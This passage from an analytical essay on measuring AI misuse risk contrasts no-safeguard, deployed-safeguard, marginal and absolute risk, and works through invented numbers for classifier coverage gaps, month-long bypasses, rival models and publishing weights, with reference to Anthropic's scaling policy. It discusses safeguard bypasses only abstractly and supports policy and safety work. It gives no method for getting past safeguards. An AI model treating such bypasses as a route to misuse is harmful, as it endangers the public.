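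Attackers can also switch to another company's model, give up or wait. If they expect a bypass or a better model in a few months, they may hold off until then, so little misuse just after release is weak evidence about the rest of the year. Medical records rarely have this problem because patients don't choose when events such as heart attacks happen.

### One world and few disasters

Treating the whole deployment as the unit of study solves the problem of interference between its users, but leaves only one unit. Other companies' models add less information than independent units would, because many of the same attackers target them and the same bypasses sometimes work on them. Having so few units is a bigger problem when the harm is rare. To rule out a rate of one disaster per century with 95% confidence, somebody would have to watch an unchanging deployment for about 300 years without seeing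 one.

Researchers therefore measure more common events, such as completing a laboratory task. Even these can be too rare to give a clear answer, as in the Active Site trial, and such trials are slow to set up. METR puts the cost of that trial at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. It considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

Researchers disagree about how to handle such limited evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, stricter than the usual 0.05. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do.

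A strict standard helps prevent false alarms, but in safety work missing a real effect can be more dangerous. A small trial's failure to reach the 0.005 level is little evidence that a model is safe. Detailed description can show where novices get stuck and what a better model might change, but it can't alone show how large the risk could be. The most useful result for deciding whether to release a model is often the upper end of the range of effects consistent with the data.

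### Bounds, policies and forecasts

The safety case handles doubtful assumptions with conservative bounds. The developer doesn't need to know how skilled attackers are if it can show that its testers are more skilled. This works well when the direction of an error is clear, but conservative estimates compound. If five inputs that multiply together are each double their true value, the result is 32 times the true value. The paper warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

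Upper bounds are also a poor measure of how much a safeguard reduces risk. Suppose cautious estimates put the risk at no more than 20 incidents a year without a safeguard and no more than 5 with it. The true figures could be 4 and 3.5, in which case the safeguard would prevent half an incident a year rather than the 15 found by subtracting one bound from the other.

In medicine, the composite risk gives an upper limit on the untreated risk with few assumptions. The equivalent for misuse would count every blocked or banned attempt as a successful attack. If 1 attack succeeded and the safeguards stopped 30, there would have been at most 31 without them. But this limit fails if the safeguards also discourage people from trying, because those people are never counted. In medicine, all patients are in the data from the start, whether or not they later need treatment.

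A different reply is to define the risk for a whole deployment policy, as R(π) does. The policy includes planned updates, exemptions and repairs, so a change of version no longer violates consistency if the policy allowed for it. Shared bypasses and attackers' reactions become part of the outcome. But the estimate then applies to the policy as a whole, so it can't show which safeguard reduced the risk.

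Paskov and colleagues suggest combining uplift studies with scenario analysis and forecasting when the question changes faster than trials can answer it. A forecaster might estimate how many attacks would occur if a developer removed one classifier, repaired bypasses within a week and kept everything else the same. Forecasters can draw on evidence that no statistical model could combine, but they still have to make causal assumptions about what removing the classifier would change. Writing the scenario down makes those assumptions easier to challenge. Experts have been wrong about much simpler questions, including the results of the Active Site trial, so developers should ask them for some predictions that can be checked soon, such as how many public bypasses will appear in the next six months.

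Developers can use all three together. The policy defines the estimand, while bounds and forecasts are ways to estimate it. Bounds suit the parts that a developer can test, such as how long a skilled team needs to get past the safeguards. Developers have to rely mostly on forecasts for how many people will try and what they will do when the safeguards stop them.

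## Matching the risk to the decision, with a worked example

Anyone who estimates misuse risk has to choose which safeguards to assume and what, if anything, to compare the result with. The first choice makes the result a no-safeguard, deployed-safeguard or later-safeguard risk. For the second, the developer of a model with classifiers could compare the harm it expects with the harm in a world without AI, or with the harm in today's world if it withdrew its own model. It could also report the expected harm without a comparison.

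Any safeguard assumption can go with any comparison. "Low risk" doesn't specify either one, so two developers who both use the phrase may be answering different questions.

### Three comparisons

Let H(s, o) be the expected number of successful attacks in a year if a developer runs its model under safeguards s while other developers offer the models o. A zero for s or o means that the corresponding model or models do not exist. H counts all successful attacks of the stated kind, including those by people who used no AI, so it is broader than misuse risk.

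Uplift over no model is the harm that a model would add to a world without AI:

H(s, 0) − H(0, 0).

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* calculates an uplift in risk but describes the baseline in two ways. The formulas use a world with no AI assistant, while the summary uses the existing level of risk if the developer doesn't deploy this particular assistant. Today, that existing level includes the risk from attackers using other companies' models.

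The summary's version is closer to marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to a world where other developers' models are already available:

H(s, o) − H(0, o).

Absolute risk is harder to pin down. In its February risk report, Anthropic used the term for the risk across the whole industry if all developers had models and practices similar to its own. In this notation that is

H(s, s).

It describes a hypothetical world, because other developers do not copy Anthropic. Anthropic also wrote about the risk that AI would impose, so a reader could reasonably subtract H(0, 0), the attacks that would happen without any AI.

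Marginal risk can be zero for every developer even when AI has made the world much more dangerous. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and attackers succeed once a year in total, compared with 0.1 times a year without AI. If one company shut down, attackers would switch to the other's model and succeed just as often. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although together they cause 0.9 extra attacks a year. The absolute risk of either company's approach is 1 attack a year, which includes the increase that marginal risk leaves out.

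A moving baseline has a similar effect over time. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, and each new model raises their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points over the best model already on sale. Each release adds 0.1 successful attacks a year, so after ten releases AI adds one a year. Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 also compares a new model with an existing one. This helps someone decide whether to replace one with the other, but it can't show how much risk the two have added compared with the time before either existed.

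### What the frameworks measure

Large AI developers publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or needs more protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The policy uses several quantities to assess risk from chemical and biological weapons.

| What Anthropic assesses | Safeguards assumed | Compared with |
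|---|---|---|
| Whether a model could significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons | None, since this concerns ability | Not stated |
| Whether a model could replace the rare specialists needed for new weapons | None, since this concerns ability | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Whether people become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights | Those in place | Not stated |
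| The "absolute risk" that remains for each threat | Those in place | Nothing |
| The "marginal" risk of Anthropic's models | Those in place | A world with other developers' models |

The 2023 baseline, which appears only in a footnote, is a good choice because it stays fixed as models improve, so many small increases in risk are still counted together. The third row would benefit from a similar footnote. If "more likely" means more likely than with today's rival models, a developer could meet the standard partly because its rivals are careless. If it means more likely than without AI, the standard is much stricter.

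In the fourth row, "absolute" has a different meaning than in the February report. Anthropic's policy defines remaining absolute risk as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", which is close to deployed-safeguard risk for its own models. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic refers to the absolute risk that AI systems such as its own impose across the industry. The two could differ greatly, because a company with 1% of the world's users might leave little risk from its own models even if the same practices across the whole industry would leave a great deal.

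The February ratings also depend on safeguards to different degrees. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low", assuming classifiers, vetting and protection against theft. It rated the risk from new weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The only current measure it listed for new weapons was continued monitoring of what its models could do, and it judged that its best model could not yet help well-resourced groups make them. The first rating therefore depends heavily on the safeguards, while the second seems to rest mainly on the model's limits. If the classifiers failed, Anthropic would have to revise the first rating much more than the second, but a reader could not tell this from the ratings alone.

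Anthropic has changed its preferred comparison. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 analysis from an American think tank, notes that one tentative threshold required the misuse risk from AI to be roughly equal to the risk without AI. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic instead promised measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", regardless of what other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

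The company gave up the unconditional promise in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument for considering marginal risk, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, the result is the same as in the two-company example above.

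Anthropic has tried to limit that danger. It says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little marginal risk. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead while industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and how the comparison affected its decision. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, welcomes the August report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk.

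Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risk from a model that people have already downloaded is unavoidable because nobody can now remove it, but this isn't true of a rival's hosted model, since its developer could still add safeguards or a government could order it to. Counting the hosted model's risk as unavoidable may make a developer's own release look safer than it is.

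According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first one. California, New York and the European Union, through the codes of practice under its AI Act, have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Frameworks with similar structures can still limit different quantities. For example, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its evaluations put its models close to a "high risk threshold". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* cites this as an example of models approaching dangerous levels of capability, so despite its name, the threshold in that statement concerned what the models could do rather than how much harm to expect from releasing them. Before comparing one company's rating with another's, or with a legal requirement, a reader should check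 whether each applies before or after safeguards and what baseline each uses.

### Judging models before and after safeguards

One reason to assess a model without its safeguards is that the result is available while the developer can still build protections. The result also stays valid when the developer later changes a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in August.

Safeguards can fail without the developer noticing, which is another reason to assess risk without them. The contractor gap led Anthropic to revise its February rating for known weapons, but it did not affect what the models could do without classifiers. A developer also has an incentive to believe that its own safeguards work, and this optimism has less effect on an assessment that leaves them out.

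However, a rule based only on ability would treat a carefully protected model and an unprotected one alike, so developers would gain nothing by building better safeguards. The risk to the public also comes from the model as the developer offers it, with whatever safeguards it has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. This is largely right for a hosted model, but the same weights would be far more dangerous if someone stole them.

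*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* suggests a way to connect the two judgements. Its hypothetical developer argues that the safeguarded model poses no more risk than a less capable model would without safeguards. The developer relies on this comparison because tests have shown that its model is capable enough to help attackers. If a company could acceptably release the less capable model without safeguards, the safeguarded one should be acceptable too.

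This equivalence holds only while the safeguards work. Models A and C each lead to 1 serious incident a year with safeguards, but without them A would lead to 20 a year and C to 1.2. A rating based on risk after safeguards treats the two the same, yet a failure that left A unprotected for a month would add about 1.6 incidents, more than A normally causes in a year. The same failure would add about 0.02 for C. Developers should therefore publish the risk both with and without safeguards. The risk with safeguards indicates how much harm to expect while they work, and the gap between the two shows how much more to expect if they fail.

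A threshold on ability has its own weakness, because a developer can rewrite it. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026 to track its main concern more closely. The new threshold depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, and Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, worries about looking at that path alone. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher, particularly when a release is pending. A developer that changes a threshold could at least report its latest models against both the old and new wording.

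Rules about safeguards raise the same problem of wording. Anthropic's earlier policies listed the controls required at each capability level. The company now considers such lists too rigid for future models and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. A developer could install every control on a list and still be unsafe, because the list specifies the safeguards, s, but not the resulting risk, R(s). When a rule instead sets the risk to aim for and requires an argument, the developer chooses the safeguards, so it is important that the argument describe them precisely.

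### An invented model

This example uses invented numbers to show how much each choice can matter. People make 100 attempts a year at a certain kind of large-scale attack, spread evenly over the year. To begin with, the example assumes that only one AI model exists and that every attacker uses it. An attempt's chance of success would be 0.1% without the model, and is 1% if the model has no safeguards at the time of the attempt and 0.2% if it has them.

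| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected successes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 × 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Model with no safeguards | 100 × 1% | 1.0 |
| Safeguards that cover every attempt | 100 × 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 5% of attempts escape the safeguards | 95 × 0.2% + 5 × 1% | 0.24 |
| Safeguards start after three months | 25 × 1% + 75 × 0.2% | 0.40 |
| A complete bypass lasts one month | 8.33 × 1% + 91.67 × 0.2% | 0.27 |

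All of these are answers to the question "How risky is this model?", and the highest misuse risk in the table is five times the lowest.

A small gap in the safeguards can contribute a disproportionate share of the risk. In the fourth row, only one attempt in twenty escapes the safeguards, but those attempts account for about a fifth of the expected successes. In the fifth row, the three months before the safeguards start add 0.25 of the 0.40 total. Quoting only that 0.25 as the risk for the year would leave out more than a third of the total.

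The figures are expected numbers of successful attacks in the year, and the safeguards would look less effective if the figures were probabilities. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in the year is about 63% without safeguards and 18% with them. The safeguards cut the expected number by a factor of 5 but the probability by only 3.5, because a year with several successful attacks counts the same as a year with one.

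### Changing the assumptions

So far, the example has assumed 100 attempts both with and without safeguards. Suppose instead that another 50 people try when they hear the model has no safeguards. Successes without safeguards would rise to 1.5 a year, so the safeguards would prevent 1.3 a year instead of 0.8, partly by deterring attempts. A red team couldn't measure this deterrence by attacking the model, because its testers have already agreed to try.

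A publicly known bypass could attract people in the same way. If attempts rose by half during the bypass month, that year's total would be about 0.31 rather than 0.27.

Now suppose a rival's model already gives attackers a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, attackers again make 100 attempts a year, and they pick the better tool. Before the first model's release, the expected number of successes is 0.5 a year. If its developer releases it with safeguards that cover every attempt, attackers stay with the rival's model, and the release adds no successes. If the developer releases it without safeguards, attackers switch to it and the expected total rises to 1.0 a year, so the release adds 0.5.

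The comparison now makes a large difference to how the safeguarded model looks:

- Its uplift over no model is 0.1, from a total of 0.1 without AI to 0.2 with this model alone.
- Its marginal risk is zero, because attackers prefer the rival.
- Its absolute risk in Anthropic's industry-wide sense is 0.2, because that would be the total if the rival had the same model and safeguards.

A government should expect 0.5 in the coming year, which differs from all of these figures and comes entirely from the rival. The developer can truthfully say that its release makes the situation no worse and that the situation would improve if the rival copied its practices. Neither statement would remain a good guide if the rival improved its safeguards until its model gave attackers no help. The marginal risk of the developer's model would then rise from zero to 0.1 without any change to the model or its safeguards.

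If attackers have a 0.5% chance of success with the rival model, the protected model adds risk only when its safeguards fail. If five of the 100 attempts escape the safeguards, each succeeds 1% of the time instead of 0.5%, so the model adds 0.025 expected successes. A three-month delay in starting the safeguards adds 0.125, and a one-month bypass adds about 0.04. The developer would do more for public safety by closing these gaps than by making a working classifier stricter, since attackers who face the classifier already do better with the rival. This result depends on attackers knowing which model is better for them. Some would choose badly, and others would combine the two.

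When safeguards can fail, estimating absolute risk also requires an assumption about whether different companies' safeguards fail at the same time. If the whole industry is like this developer, each company's model might have its own one-month bypass. If every bypass occurs in the same month, the total is 0.27, as for one company. If three companies' bypasses occur in different months and attackers move from one model to the next, attackers have an unprotected model for a quarter of the year. The total is then 0.40, even if each company runs its safeguards as well as in the single-company case.

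### Which risk each decision needs

The table matches four decisions to the risks relevant to them. Its numbers come from the earlier, simpler version of the example, with 100 attempts and no rival.

| Decision | Safeguards to assume | Useful comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are safeguards necessary? | None of those under consideration | No model | 1.0 against 0.1 |
| Should the developer release the model? | Those that users will meet, with likely failures | No release, or a later one | 0.30 against 0.1 |
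| Should it loosen a safeguard? | The current set, with and without the change | The current arrangement | 1.0 against 0.24, if it removes them all |
| Should it publish the weights? | Only those that survive in downloaded copies | Hosting the model | Up to 1.0 against 0.2, every year |

**Whether safeguards are necessary.** This decision should be based on the no-safeguard risk. Using deployed-safeguard risk would be circular, since a developer could cite the low risk with its classifiers as evidence that the model didn't need them. Marginal risk is also a poor guide. With the rival available, the unsafeguarded model adds 0.5 instead of 0.9, and with an equally capable unprotected rival it would add nothing. Two developers could then each conclude that safeguards were unnecessary because the other had none.

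**Whether to release.** The developer needs the risk under the safeguards that people will actually meet, including the failures it should expect. If it expects both a 5% gap and a bypass lasting a month, the figure is

11/12 × 0.24 + 1/12 × 1.0 = 0.30.

Under a threshold of 0.25, the developer would release the model if it assumed perfect coverage and hold it back if it included both failures in its risk estimate.

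The developer may also be able to delay the release. Suppose the safeguards need three more months of work. Releasing the model now, without them, gives 0.40 expected successful attacks over the year. If the developer waits, 25 attempts are made with no model and 75 with the safeguarded one, which gives 0.175 expected successful attacks. The delay therefore prevents 0.225 expected successful attacks, which the developer can weigh against three months of lost benefits. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Judging such a pause on misuse grounds would mean comparing the risk of releasing the models then with the risk of releasing them once the measures were ready.

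A developer should look at both marginal risk, which shows what the release would change, and absolute risk, in case its rivals are measuring their own marginal risk against its model. To decide on a release, it also needs some view of the benefits, and Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

The decision whether to loosen a safeguard depends on the difference between the risk with the change and the risk without it. The developer in the example observes a rate close to 0.24, but can't tell from it whether removing the safeguards would raise the rate to 0.25, 1.0 or 1.5. The same problem underlies medicine's prediction paradox.

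Most proposals to loosen a safeguard cover only some users. In an October 2024 plan on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described vetting as a "compensating control" for partners whose work requires different safeguards. The company would judge both the partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of the work. Suppose a group responsible for 5 of the 100 attempts applies for an exemption. Exempting everyone in it would raise the total from 0.2 to 0.24. If vetting turned away nine tenths of the group's would-be attackers, the total would be 0.204. Vetting would prevent nearly all the added harm only if it could identify the few dangerous applicants, so the developer needs evidence of how well it does that.

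**Whether to publish the weights.** The relevant estimate for this decision is close to the no-safeguard risk. In the example, that risk is up to 1.0 expected successes a year, compared with 0.2 for a hosted model whose safeguards cover every attempt. The estimate should also cover more than one year, because publication is permanent. If nothing else changed, the expected total over five years would be up to 5 successes with published weights and 1 with hosting.

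In May 2025, Anthropic explained why its security standard did not cover the most sophisticated insiders. It wrote that its main concern about known weapons involved large numbers of users with access to unguarded models, and that a universal bypass of the safeguards was more likely than theft to cause this. Publishing the weights would also give large numbers of users that access.

The marginal-risk defence of publishing weights is strongest when an equally capable model can already be downloaded, because attackers would gain little and nobody could take the older model away from them. The defence is weaker if the rival model is hosted. With the rival at 0.5%, publishing adds 0.5 successes in the first year. If the rival's developer then withdraws its model, the published model adds 0.9 successes in every later year, and its developer can do nothing to prevent them.

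### A complete statement

After all this, the developer in the example might publish the following sentence: "With its safeguards in place, the model poses a low risk of misuse." A reader couldn't tell whether the sentence refers to the 0.2 expected successes with full coverage, the 0.30 with likely failures or the zero marginal risk given a rival. If the developer means the 0.30, which is also an uplift of 0.20 over no model, it could replace the sentence with this estimand:

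> We estimate the expected number of attacks worldwide that are carried out with our model's help and each kill at least 100 people. We count attacks from attempts made in the twelve months after public release, even if the deaths occur later. We assume that we host the model throughout, its weights stay secure, and the refusal training, weapons classifiers, fallback model and account bans in place on release day remain in use. We include attempts by exempt users and through any route the classifiers don't cover, which we expect to be 5% of all attempts. We also include one complete bypass, which we expect to repair one month after it appears. We assume that no other AI model helps with these attacks. Our main figure is the number of attacks with our model's help. We separately report how many more attacks would occur worldwide, including those without AI, than if we never released the model.
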